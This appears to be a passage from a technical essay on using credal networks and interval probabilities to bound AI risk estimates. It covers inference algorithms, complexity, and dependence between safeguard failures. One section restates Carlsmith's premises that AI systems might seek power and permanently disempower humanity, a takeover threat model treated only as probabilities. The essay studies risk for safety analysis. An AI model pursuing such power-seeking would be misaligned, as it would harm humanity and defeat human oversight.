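For a trusted failure probability of 0.25 and ε = 0.1, the interval is 0.225 to 0.325. Its width always equals ε. When ε = 0, the estimate is unchanged, and when ε = 1, the interval is vacuous (0 to 1). It then stays vacuous after new data, according to NC State course slides (2022).

The interval usually isn't centred on the estimate, and for rare events it extends much further above the estimate than below it. Suppose a trusted study estimates the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, and the analyst sets the contamination ε at 5%. The interval then runs from 0.095% to about 5.1%. The upper bound is about fifty times the estimate and comes almost entirely from ε. This may be a fair description of the analyst's position, since a 5% chance that the study is worthless matters far more than the study's 0.1% estimate. But anyone who disputes the upper bound should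 then dispute the choice of ε.

Walley's formula for counts is a special case of this method, with the observed frequency as the trusted estimate and ε = s/(N + s). This gives a way to judge whether a proposed ε is reasonable. With s = 2, for example, choosing ε = 0.1 means trusting an estimate as much as a frequency from 18 tests.

### Orderings and words

Some experts refuse to give numbers but will make comparisons. The mathematician I. J. Good thought that most subjective probabilities belong only to some interval of values. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he recommended using inequalities as inputs to probability theory and expecting only inequalities as results.

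Comparisons with a coin or a die can turn an ordering into an interval without the expert having to invent a number. An expert might say that the safeguard is less likely to fail than a fair coin is to land heads, but more likely to fail than a die is to show a six. These comparisons put the probability of failure between 1/6 and 1/2, the same interval that one failure in four tests gives with s = 2.

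Ordinary words are much less reliable, as the 1951 estimate of a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia shows. Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that agreed on this wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official and his colleagues had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members and found that each had meant somewhat different odds.

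The estimate's interval, 0.2 to 0.8, therefore runs from the lowest to the highest of several people's opinions. The phrase had hidden this disagreement even from the board members. A follow-up estimate, *NIE 29 1* (1951), still repeated the phrase and said that new Satellite military preparations gave it "added emphasis".

Kent and a colleague tried to fix the problem with a table of terms. Their first version had eleven terms, each with its own odds, but they decided the intelligence data could not support such fine distinctions. They settled on five terms, each with a margin around its odds.

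| Term | Kent's figure and margin | As an interval |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 0.87 to 0.99 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 0.02 to 0.12 |

Kent also wanted analysts to reserve the bare word "possible" for important events whose odds they could not estimate. In a credal network, the word used this way corresponds to an almost vacuous interval, which excludes only impossibility and certainty.

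The table has no term for probabilities between 12% and 20%, or between zero and 2%. The 1.75% probability of harm in the running example falls in the second gap, as would many estimates of AI catastrophe. A table also works only if writers and readers both use it, and Kent gave up on getting his colleagues to adopt one. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reports a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other terms. An analyst who takes an interval from the wording of a report should therefore ask the writers what they meant.

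### Are the ends any easier to know?

The main objection to all these methods is that an interval replaces one unjustified number with two. An analyst who rejects 0.25 because the evidence does not single it out has no better evidence for bounds of exactly 0.1 and 0.4. Computing the bounds with a formula doesn't remove the difficulty, since someone still has to choose s or ε.

In *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness*, Rinard (2017) illustrates the objection with the proposition that you will find a four-leaf clover tomorrow. No single number, precise to the millionth decimal place, seems to express your confidence in this. But an interval also needs an exact upper end, and 0.0001 seems as arbitrary as 0.00009 or 0.000121. Rinard accepts that the ends may seem less arbitrary in some cases, such as when all you know is that a chance lies between 0.2 and 0.4, but thinks most cases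 are not like this.

One reply is to let the ends of the interval be vague, so that some values are clearly inside it, some clearly outside and some borderline. Elga mentions this option in a footnote to *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* and credits it to the philosopher Scott Sturgeon. Rinard answers that vague ends create a new sharp line between the clear cases and the borderline ones. Adding endless levels of borderline cases of borderline cases still leaves an exact limit to the values that are not borderline at any level. Giving each value a degree of truth leaves an exact limit to those that are completely true. Lyon (2017) also treats degrees of belief as vague. This view suggests a way of combining several people's beliefs, and Lyon reports empirical evidence that it improves accuracy. Vague ends could therefore be useful in practice even if Rinard's philosophical objection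 is right.

Another reply is that the interval only partially describes a state of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walley thought that most imprecise models capture only some of a person's dispositions to bet. Rinard similarly treats an interval as a partial description, and allows one person to have several accurate descriptions at different levels of detail. Someone can truthfully say that a town is between 10 and 50 kilometres away without believing that 10 and 50 are special. In the same way, the analyst can rule out failure probabilities above 0.4 without claiming that plausible values stop exactly at 0.4.

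This is a good answer to the charge of false precision, but it makes intervals less informative, because a wider interval is always safer and 0 to 1 is the safest. Rinard accepts this consequence and argues that no description of belief can be both fully accurate and as specific as possible. An analyst building an AI risk model has to decide how much detail to give up, and the objection doesn't help with that choice.

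A more practical defence is to move the ends of an interval and check whether the decision changes. Under the rule that forbids a release with more than a 2% chance of serious harm, raising the point estimate for S from 0.25 to 0.3 reverses the verdict, because the probability of harm rises from 1.75% to 2.1%. Raising the upper end of the interval for S from 0.4 to 0.45 raises the upper bound on harm from 7.2% to 8.1%, but the rule leaves the decision open either way. If the limit were 7.5%, however, the same change would take the upper bound past it, and the analyst would have to defend the choice of 0.4 as carefully as any point estimate.

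## How are the bounds computed, and at what cost?

Once the intervals are set, the analyst has to find the smallest and largest probability of harm they allow. In the running example, this takes only multiplication. The probability of harm is still P(C) × P(S) × P(H | C and S), but each of the three factors now has a lower and an upper endpoint, which gives eight combinations of endpoints.

| Dangerous capability | Safeguard failure | Harm if both hold | Probability of harm |
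|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.3% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.8% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 1.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 7.2% |

The smallest product, 0.1%, is the lower bound and the largest, 7.2%, is the upper bound. Including the two intervals for E gives the strong extension 32 corners, but these intervals have no effect on harm, so the analyst can leave them out.

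Raising any of the three numbers raises the probability of harm, so the analyst could have found the upper bound by combining the three upper ends, without making the list. This shortcut does not work for every network. Suppose two automatic controllers decide independently whether to shut a system down, and damage follows if exactly one of them acts. The first acts with a probability a between 0.3 and 0.9, and the second with a probability b between 0.2 and 0.9. The probability of damage is a(1 − b) + b(1 − a).

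| a | b | Probability of damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

Raising a makes damage more likely when b is below 0.5 and less likely when b is above it. The bounds on the probability of damage are 0.18 and 0.74. An analyst who entered both upper ends to get the worst case would instead get 0.18, the best case.

### Why the extremes lie at corners

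Both tables list only the ends of the intervals, although the true values could lie anywhere between them. If every number in a network of yes-or-no variables is fixed except one, x, then each combination of events that uses x's row of the table contains either x or 1 − x as a factor, exactly once. The probability of any event is therefore a straight line in x, of the form u + vx. The ends are enough because a straight line over an interval is highest at one of them.

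So the analyst can start from any choice of values, move one number to whichever end of its interval does not lower the result, and then do the same with each of the others. Every number is then at an end, and the result is at least as high as it was at the start. The same argument, with the directions reversed, applies to the lower bound. A probability given some evidence is one linear function of x divided by another, which also either rises throughout or falls throughout as x increases, provided the evidence keeps a positive probability. Mauá and Cozman prove the general version for variables with any number of values, as long as the analyst specifies the rows separately.

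This reduces an infinite set of Bayesian networks to a finite one, but the finite set can be enormous because k intervals can have up to 2ᵏ corners. The times below assume a computer that solves a million ordinary Bayesian networks per second.

| Intervals that affect the answer | Bayesian networks to solve | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about a millisecond |
| 20 | about 1 million | about a second |
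| 30 | about 1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 13 days |
| 60 | about 1 billion billion | over 36,000 years |

Even a small model can have sixty intervals. A yes-or-no variable with two yes-or-no parents has four rows in its table, so fifteen such variables are enough. The number of networks grows even faster with three-valued variables, because each of their rows can have more than two corners. A million networks per second is also optimistic for large graphs, because the sum inside each Bayesian network can itself have an exponential number of terms.

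### Passing intervals along the arrows

In 1998, Fagiuoli and Zaffalon published 2U ("2-Updating"), an exact method that avoids listing the corners. It works only when all variables are yes-or-no and the graph is a polytree, meaning that it has no loops even ignoring the direction of the arrows. The running example qualifies, since its connections run from E to C to H to S without forming a loop. Adding an arrow from C to S would create a loop through C, H and S.

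2U adapts an algorithm that Pearl developed for ordinary Bayesian networks. In Pearl's algorithm, each variable passes its neighbours a "message", a few numbers that summarise everything on its side of the graph. In 2U, the messages are intervals. 2U calculates the probability that the evaluation raises a flag as follows.

1. C has no parents, so it passes its own interval, 0.2 to 0.6, to E.
2. For the lower bound, E uses the lower ends of its own two rows, 0.6 and 0.05, and tries both ends of the message from C. The results are 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16 and 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.38. The smaller one, 0.16, is the lower bound.
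3. For the upper bound, E uses the upper ends of its rows, 0.9 and 0.2. The results are 0.34 and 0.62, so the upper bound is 0.62.
4. If another variable depended on E, it would receive only the numbers 0.16 and 0.62. It would not need to know which values of C and E had produced them.

The fourth step avoids the need to check every corner. A chain of 30 yes-or-no variables has 59 intervals, and so more than 500 million billion corners, but 2U repeats this small step only 29 times. However, the computation in each step grows quickly with the number of parents, because 2U has to try every combination of the incoming intervals' endpoints.

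Messages also travel against the arrows when there is evidence. A flag from the evaluation is at least 0.6/0.2 = 3 times and at most 0.9/0.05 = 18 times as probable from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. If the evaluation raises a flag, E passes this interval up to C, which combines it with its own.

2U requires yes-or-no variables because a single interval can fully describe the probabilities of such a variable. For a variable with three values, the algorithm would have to pass on a whole set of distributions, and that set can gain corners at each step. 2U also requires a graph without loops, because in a loop one variable, C, can affect the answer by two routes. The messages on those routes might then be computed with inconsistent values of P(C), such as 0.2 on one and 0.6 on the other.

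Researchers have extended 2U in several ways. Loopy 2U repeatedly passes intervals around a graph with loops in the hope that they settle, an approach that often works reasonably well for ordinary Bayesian networks. A generalised version replaces each variable that has more than two values with a cluster of yes-or-no variables. Another method, IPE, removes arrows until a polytree is left and then runs 2U on it.

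### Searching with fewer corners

Outside polytrees of yes-or-no variables, an analyst can still avoid checking most corners by discarding early those that cannot produce a bound. In the running example, combining the intervals for C and S gives possible values for P(C and S) of 0.02, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.24. The middle two cannot produce the smallest or largest probability of harm, so dropping them before bringing in the interval for H leaves four products to compare instead of eight.

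Credal variable elimination removes variables from the calculation one at a time, as the standard algorithm for Bayesian networks does, but keeps a list of the results that different corners could produce. For an upper bound, each item on the list records the probability of the evidence occurring with the event in question and the probability of the evidence occurring without it. If one item's first probability is at least as high as another's and its second is no higher, the other item can't lead to a higher bound, so the algorithm deletes it. The final bound is exact. In the worst case the list still grows exponentially, although Mauá and Cozman report that in tests it usually stayed short enough for an ordinary computer to handle.

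De Campos and Cozman instead treated the problem as an optimisation. They maximise or minimise the probability of the event, with the entries in the probability tables as unknowns and the credal sets as constraints. This is called a multilinear program because the probability is linear in each unknown when the others are fixed. The method defines variables for intermediate results to avoid writing out an exponentially long sum. In the running example, it could define f = P(C) × P(S) and then maximise f × P(H | C and S). The method accepts inequalities directly, so it suits experts who give comparisons instead of numbers.

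A solver for such programs usually works by branch and bound. It splits the ranges of the unknowns into pieces and solves a simpler problem on each piece to get a ceiling on the answer there. It then discards every piece whose ceiling is below a value already found elsewhere. When the best value found meets the highest remaining ceiling, the answer is exact. Mauá and Cozman describe these solvers as slower than those for simpler kinds of programs and prone to numerical instability.

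ApproxLP, which Alessandro Antonucci and co-authors published in 2015, is faster than exact methods but only approximates the bounds. It starts from arbitrary values inside the credal sets, such as their centres. It then lets the probabilities in one variable's table vary while holding all the others fixed. This leaves a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which computers solve quickly. The method keeps the best values, moves to the next table, and repeats until changing any single table no longer improves the result.

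In the controllers example, a search that changes one number at a time can miss the upper bound on the probability of damage. Suppose the search starts at the centres, a = 0.6 and b = 0.55, and adjusts a first. Lowering a raises the probability slightly, so a moves to 0.3. Raising b then increases the probability further, so b moves to 0.9, and the probability reaches 0.66. The search stops there because changing a alone or b alone can't raise it any more. The true upper bound is 0.74, at a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, and the search could reach it from there only by changing both numbers at once. It would have found this bound if it had adjusted b first. Repeating the search from several starting points makes a miss less likely but doesn't rule it out.

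### Errors on the safe side and on the unsafe side

The interval from ApproxLP is an inner bound, which means it lies inside the exact interval and may be too narrow. Each end is a probability computed from a Bayesian network whose tables satisfy all the constraints, so both ends are possible, but the method can miss the worst probability that the constraints allow.

Outer bounds, by contrast, contain the exact interval but may be too wide, usually because the calculation treats one uncertain number as if it were several. In the flag example, the probability of a flag is P(C) × P(E | C) + P(not C) × P(E | not C), where P(C) runs from 0.2 to 0.6 and P(not C) from 0.4 to 0.8. Plain interval arithmetic combines the upper ends and gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.70, but this makes P(C) and P(not C) sum to 1.4 instead of 1. The same mistake at the lower end gives 0.14. The resulting range of 0.14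 to 0.70 is about a fifth wider than the exact range of 0.16 to 0.62.

Tessem's interval propagation, from the early 1990s, is fast because it passes on only bounds and discards the relationships between the underlying numbers. Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2022) also ignore such relationships to save computation, but in a more refined way. They first rewrite the network as a probabilistic circuit, a long arrangement of sums and products in which one table entry can appear in many places. Then they allow that entry to take different values in different places, which yields an upper bound that is never too low.

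| Method | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Listing all corners | exact | the number of corners doubles with each interval |
| 2U | exact | only polytrees of yes-or-no variables |
| Credal variable elimination | exact | the list of candidates can explode |
| Multilinear programming | exact if the solver finishes | slow, sometimes numerically unstable |
| ApproxLP | inner bound | can stop at the wrong corner |
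| Interval propagation | outer bound | can be much too wide |
| Circuit relaxation | outer bound | too wide when many appearances disagree |

In a safety argument, it matters whether a bound is inner or outer. Suppose the rule forbids a release with more than a 2% chance of serious harm, and the network is too large to solve exactly. If ApproxLP gives an inner upper bound of 1.9%, the developer cannot claim that the risk is within the limit, because the search may have missed a corner where it is 3%. If ApproxLP gives 2.1%, the analyst's own intervals certainly allow a probability above the limit, and a critic can produce the Bayesian network that proves it. An outer upper bound of 1.9% shows that the model satisfies the rule, but one of 2.1% may exceed the limit only because the method is imprecise.

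A developer who wants to show that a system is safe needs an outer bound, and a critic who wants to show that the safety argument fails needs an inner one. It is better to compute both. If the inner upper bound is 6.8% and the outer one is 7.5%, the exact upper bound lies between them, which is precise enough for most decisions. De Campos and Cozman also suggested giving the exact solver quickly computed inner and outer bounds, which let it discard parts of the problem sooner.

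### How hard the problem is

Faster computers and better programming will not remove the difficulty altogether. Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the worst-case work grows with the size of the input. They regard a problem as manageable if it takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The class NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time, though the number of possible solutions may be exponential. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, though this is unproven.

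One problem in NP is to split a list of whole numbers into two groups with the same sum. This is easy for 3, 5 and 8, but it can be very hard for a long list of large numbers. In 2014, Mauá and colleagues showed how to turn any such list into a polytree in which no variable has more than three values. Each number on the list gets a yes-or-no variable with a vacuous interval, 0 to 1. The corners of that interval are "certainly yes" and "certainly no", and choosing between them puts the number into one group or the other. The upper probability of the final variable's third value is 2/3 if an equal split exists and lower otherwise. It is 0.6667 for 3, 5 and 8, and 0.6664 for 3, 5 and 9, where the best split is 8 against 9. A method that always computed the upper bound quickly would therefore also solve the splitting problem quickly.

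The difficulty of computing the bounds depends on the shape of the graph and on what a missing arrow means. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) compares the strong extension with epistemic irrelevance, the weaker notion of independence. The table combines the paper's results with the special case of yes-or-no variables.

| Shape of the graph | Strong extension | Epistemic irrelevance |
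|---|---|---|
| A chain of hidden states with an observation attached to each, when the question is about the last state | polynomial | polynomial |
| A tree, in which each variable has at most one parent | NP-hard in general, polynomial if all variables are yes-or-no | polynomial |
| A polytree | NP-hard in general, polynomial if all variables are yes-or-no | NP-hard |
| A graph with loops | NP^PP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

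2U solves a tree in polynomial time when every variable is yes-or-no. Mauá and colleagues prove that inference in a tree becomes NP-hard under the strong extension if the top variable has three values, even if its probabilities are precise and all the other variables are yes-or-no. But when the analyst has observed nothing and wants only the probability of one variable, inference in a tree takes polynomial time however many values the variables have.

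On trees, bounds are easier to compute under epistemic irrelevance than under the strong extension, which is odd because epistemic irrelevance is the weaker notion of independence. Epistemic bounds are never narrower than those of the strong extension, so on a tree they can be used as easily computed outer bounds for it. These outer bounds can be loose. In one example with four yes-or-no variables and one observation, the lower probability is 4/7 (about 0.57) under the strong extension and 13/28 (about 0.46) under epistemic irrelevance.

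The last row of the table involves one more class of problem, PP, which captures the difficulty of counting. Calculating a probability in an ordinary Bayesian network with loops is a counting problem because one has to add up all the combinations in which an event happens, and finding a single one is no help. A problem in NP^PP consists of a search through exponentially many candidates in which judging even one candidate requires solving a counting problem. The credal calculation has exactly this form, since the candidates are the corners and judging a corner means solving a Bayesian network. The result holds even if all variables are yes-or-no.

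Some loops make inference harder than others. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, which has a treewidth of 1. It roughly corresponds to the number of variables a calculation has to handle at once. The running example has a treewidth of 2 because H has two parents. If treewidth stays below a fixed limit, inference takes polynomial time in ordinary Bayesian networks but remains NP-hard in credal networks.

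In 2012, Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon found that the bounds can be approximated to within any chosen error if both the treewidth and the number of values per variable stay below fixed limits. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the network and with the inverse of the error. If variables can have any number of values, no such guarantee is possible unless P = NP. The algorithm is a version of credal variable elimination that also deletes intermediate results when another is nearly as good. It makes the NP-hardness results much less of a concern for risk analysts, who don't need to know whether an upper bound is 0.6667 or 0.6664. However, its running time contains large constant factors, and Mauá and Cozman report that in practice it performs only about as well as the exact version.

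### Measured errors and run times

Worst cases may be rare, so it also helps to test methods on actual networks. *CREPO* (Cabañas and Antonucci, 2021) provides 378 randomly generated credal networks with their exact bounds, so that researchers can compare approximate methods on the same problems. The networks have at most ten variables, each with two or three values, and between two and six corners per credal set. Each network comes with one question without evidence and one with evidence, both chosen to involve as much of the graph as possible.

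One study tested ApproxLP and k-reduction, a new shortcut for credal variable elimination. K-reduction limits each intermediate set to k points. Whenever a set has more than k, the method replaces the two closest points with their midpoint. The midpoint lies inside the original set, so k-reduction also gives inner bounds.

| Method | Typical error in a bound | Speed compared with the exact method |
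|---|---|---|
| ApproxLP | 0.0058 | 32 times as fast |
| 10-reduction | 0.0011 | 87 times as fast |
| 5-reduction | 0.0045 | 147 times as fast |

The errors are root mean squares, which give large misses extra weight. An error of 0.0058, about half a percentage point, would hardly matter for an upper bound of 60%. It would matter more in the running example, where it is a twelfth of the upper bound on harm and nearly six times the lower bound. Random networks also do not resemble a model of catastrophic risk, in which many probabilities are close to zero, so the errors there could be quite different. Because Cabañas and Antonucci kept the networks small to make exact answers quick to compute, the benchmark gives little idea of how the methods behave on fifty variables with many loops, where people would most need an approximation.

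Both of the fast methods in that test give inner bounds. More recently, Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025) looked for a fast outer bound in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*. Their method divides the probability of each variable into a committed and an uncommitted part. For C, 0.2 is committed to "dangerous", 0.4 to "harmless", and the remaining 0.4 could go to either. To find the lower probability of a flag, the exact calculation multiplies the uncommitted 0.4 by the lower of the two rows, 0.05. The new method uses the product of the rows, 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. The total is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.152, slightly below the exact 0.16. A similar calculation gives an upper bound of 0.628, against an exact 0.62. The resulting range is only 3.5% wider than the exact one, which is much better than plain interval arithmetic.

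The loss of precision is usually larger. Sangalli and colleagues tested the method on chains of variables with randomly generated intervals, where they could also compute the exact bounds. With yes-or-no variables, the approximate intervals were on average 19% wider than the exact ones after one step and about 40% wider in the long run. With five values per variable, they ended up twice as wide. An improved version solves a linear program to decide how to divide the uncommitted probability. With five values, it reduced the excess width after one step from 49% to 30%. The random intervals were wider than most analysts would use, and the improved version did better on narrow ones. Even so, Sangalli and colleagues conclude that outside specific settings the method often gives intervals too wide to be a practical substitute for the exact ones.

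They also warn that some supposed outer bounds are not outer. When a variable has four values, several ways of dividing the uncommitted probability can match the original intervals. In one of their examples, a division that looks reasonable gives a lower probability of 0.54, above the exact value of 0.52. A safety case that relied on such a calculation would exclude possibilities that its own assumptions allow. They prove that one standard division always gives true outer bounds, and an analyst should look for a proof of that kind before calling any bound conservative.

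The main general tool for running these calculations is CREMA, a Java library that David Huber and colleagues released in 2020. It includes exact credal variable elimination, which needs each credal set as a list of corners, and ApproxLP, which needs each one as a list of inequalities. CREMA can convert between the two formats. Before starting a calculation, it removes every variable that cannot affect the answer, as the analyst did by hand with E. A companion Python package, crepobenchmark, loads the CREPO networks and runs the methods on them.

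### What size of network is practical

The simplest AI risk model is an attack chain in which every step must succeed: the attacker gets access to the model, gets past the safeguard, obtains working instructions and carries them out. If each step has one interval for its probability given that the earlier steps succeeded, the upper bound on the probability of a successful attack is the product of the intervals' upper ends, and the lower bound is the product of their lower ends. A chain of a hundred steps would need 200 input numbers and 198 multiplications.

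Models of ten or so variables with a few branches are nearly as easy. If no more than about twenty intervals affect the answer, listing the corners takes seconds, whatever the shape of the graph. Unlike faster methods, it also lets the analyst point to the one Bayesian network that produces the worst case and ask whether anyone believes it. Each row that stays precise halves the number of corners, so an analyst can put intervals on the most doubtful numbers first before deciding whether to add more.

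Models start to become too complex for exact methods when they include common causes. Suppose the attacker's skill affects every step of a 30-step chain. An arrow from "skill" to each step creates a loop for every pair of neighbouring steps, so 2U no longer applies. The treewidth is only 2, however, so an ordinary Bayesian network on this graph is still easy to solve, and both credal variable elimination and ApproxLP have a good chance of working. If the modeller grades skill and harm on five- or six-level scales, the lists of candidates get longer and credal variable elimination, the exact method, may fail.

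When a network has a hundred densely connected variables, its treewidth becomes large. Every known exact algorithm for ordinary Bayesian networks then takes exponential time, even when all the probabilities are precise. ApproxLP has to solve such a network repeatedly, so it is also too slow. At that size, the analyst can simplify the graph, accept crude outer bounds, or split the model into parts and solve them separately.

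## Why do the bounds get wide?

Even exact bounds can be too wide to use. In the running example, the upper bound on harm, 7.2%, is 72 times the lower bound of 0.1%. The upper end of the input interval is 3 times the lower end for C, 4 times for S and 6 times for H, and these ratios multiply to 72. Better software can't narrow this range, because the analyst's intervals allow every value in it. In other models, much of the width comes from not knowing how events are related, or from the calculation itself.

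### Multiplication along a chain

A well-known estimate of AI risk has the same structure. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues from six premises that AI systems might permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks such as hacking or scientific research, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power. In the first public version of the report, from April 2021, he gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last two columns below, which are not his, show what happens if each estimate could be off by 0.1 either way, with a cap at 1.

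| Premise, given the ones before it | Estimate | Interval | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 0.65 | 0.55 to 0.75 | 55% to 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 38.5% to 67.5% |
| Systems that don't seek power against human wishes are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 11.6% to 33.8% |
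| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.55 to 0.75 | 6.4% to 25.3% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 1.9% to 12.7% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.85 to 1 | 1.6% to 12.7% |

Carlsmith's point estimates multiply to about 5%. He described them as unstable, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. A margin of 0.1 on every premise therefore at best barely covers the change in his own estimate over about a year.

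The range from 1.6% to 12.7% is wide by some measures and narrow by others. It spans 11 percentage points, which is less than any of the six input intervals, but its upper end is nearly 8 times its lower end because the ratios multiply along the chain, as they do in the running example. The same result puts the probability of avoiding this catastrophe between 87.3% and 98.4%, which hardly looks uncertain. But a factor of 8 in the risk could matter a great deal to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

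A fixed margin widens the final range more when the probability is small. The interval from 0.3 to 0.5 contributes a factor of 1.67 to the ratio of the final upper bound to the lower one, while the interval from 0.7 to 0.9 contributes only 1.29. If the analyst could fix the third and fifth premises at exactly 0.4, the final range would shrink to between 2.9% and 8.1%. Fixing only the sixth premise, at 0.95, would leave a range of 1.8% to 12.0%.

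A shorter argument doesn't necessarily give narrower bounds. Carlsmith restates his case with only three premises, at 0.65, 0.35 and 0.20, which multiply to about 5%, as the premises of the longer version do. A margin of 0.1 on each premise gives a range from 1.4% to 10.1%, a factor of more than 7. The shorter version has fewer intervals, but two of them surround smaller probabilities, where the same margin is proportionally larger.

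When Carlsmith entered his own low-end and high-end values for all six premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. If all six premises had the same probability, it would have to be 0.46 to give 1% and 0.86 to give 40%, and neither value seems absurd for a typical premise about the next half-century. Each end of the range requires the estimates for all six premises to be wrong in the same direction, so a simulation that drew the six values independently would rarely come near either end. However, one person's errors may well be correlated, since someone who is too pessimistic about the third premise is probably too pessimistic about the fifth.

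### Unknown dependence

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities doesn't assume that the premises are independent, because the probabilities are conditional. But he warns that people may find it hard to imagine the earlier premises being true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. If the six figures were unconditional and nobody knew how the premises were related, the probability that all six hold could be anywhere from 0 to 40%.

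Two safeguards are enough to show why. Suppose each fails against 10 attacks in 100. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail against 1 attack in 100. But the same 10 attacks might defeat both, in which case the probability of a double failure is 0.1. Or each safeguard might stop everything that gets past the other, and the probability is 0. All three cases fit the same two failure rates. The general rule comes from work that the mathematician Maurice Fréchet published in 1935:

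max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

The upper limit holds because two events cannot happen together more often than the rarer one happens. The lower limit is above zero only when the two probabilities add up to more than 1, which forces the events to overlap.

The Fréchet bounds make it hard to show that adding safeguards brings the risk very low. If safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, the probability that all fail is 0.1% with three safeguards and 0.01% with four. When the dependence is unknown, the upper bound stays at 10% however many safeguards the developer adds. The analyst often knows a little more, for instance that an attack which beats one safeguard is, if anything, more likely to beat another. With two safeguards, this raises the lower bound from 0 to 1% but leaves the upper bound, the one that matters for safety, at 10%.

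Intervals in a credal network's tables don't by themselves account for unknown dependence between safeguards. If two safeguards each have a failure probability between 5% and 15%, and the graph has no arrow between them, the strong extension puts the probability that both fail between 0.25% and 2.25%. If each fails with probability exactly 10% but their dependence is unknown, the probability that both fail can be anywhere from 0 to 10%. To allow for unknown dependence, the analyst can draw an arrow from the first safeguard to the second and enter a vacuous interval (0 to 1) for the second's failure probability in the row where the first has failed.

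In the running example, the missing arrow between C and S has a similar effect. If the analyst makes no assumption about how the two are related, P(C and S) can be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, so the bounds on harm widen from 0.1–7.2% to 0–12%.

Between independence and total ignorance there is room for partial knowledge. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, let the analyst give an interval for the correlation ρ between two events and then use

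P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) + ρ √( P(A)(1 − P(A)) P(B)(1 − P(B)) ),

cutting the result off at the Fréchet bounds. The cut-off is necessary because some probabilities rule out some correlations. Events with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, for example, can't have a correlation of −1, and the formula alone would give their conjunction a probability of −0.123. For the two safeguards, it reduces to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. A correlation of 0.2 therefore nearly triples the probability of a double failure, to 2.8%.

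Miralles-Dolz and colleagues tested the method on a pressure tank's fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures make the system fail. They compared the results when component failures were assumed to be independent, when some correlations were known and others weren't, and when nothing was known about dependence. In one version, every component had an interval for its failure probability. In another, they treated the relays' failure rates as estimates from limited test data and asked how probable it was that the tank met a limit of 10 failures in 100,000.

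| What the analyst assumes about dependence | Failures per 100,000 (interval version) | Probability of meeting the limit (test-data version) |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 2.95 to 4.05 | 0.969 to 1 |
| Mixed | 2.95 to 6.55 | 0.88 to 1 |
| Nothing | 2.50 to 19.05 | 0 to 1 |

The tank almost certainly meets the limit if independence holds, but without that assumption the same component data give no guarantee that it does.

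Dependence between component failures is easy to confuse with dependence between the analyst's errors about the failure rates. The errors may be dependent because, for example, the same laboratory tested both components. Separate intervals in a credal network already allow for dependent errors, but not for dependent failures.

*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) treats unknown dependence as an optimisation problem. For the two safeguards, the unknowns are the probabilities of four outcomes: both fail, only the first fails, only the second fails, and neither fails. These probabilities must add up to 1, and each safeguard's total probability of failure must be 0.1. Linear programming then gives the smallest and largest possible probabilities that both fail, which are 0 and 0.1.

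Iskandar's method does the same for quantities with many values by cutting each into slices of known probability. His example is a decision about how many animals in an imported herd to test for disease. The four uncertain inputs are the infection rate, the cost of an outbreak, and two measures of the test's accuracy. Cutting each into 20 slices gives 160,000 combinations. He found that analyses that ignored or simplified the dependence between inputs produced narrower ranges of plausible outcomes. He also remarks that analysts very often assume independence and rarely examine that assumption.

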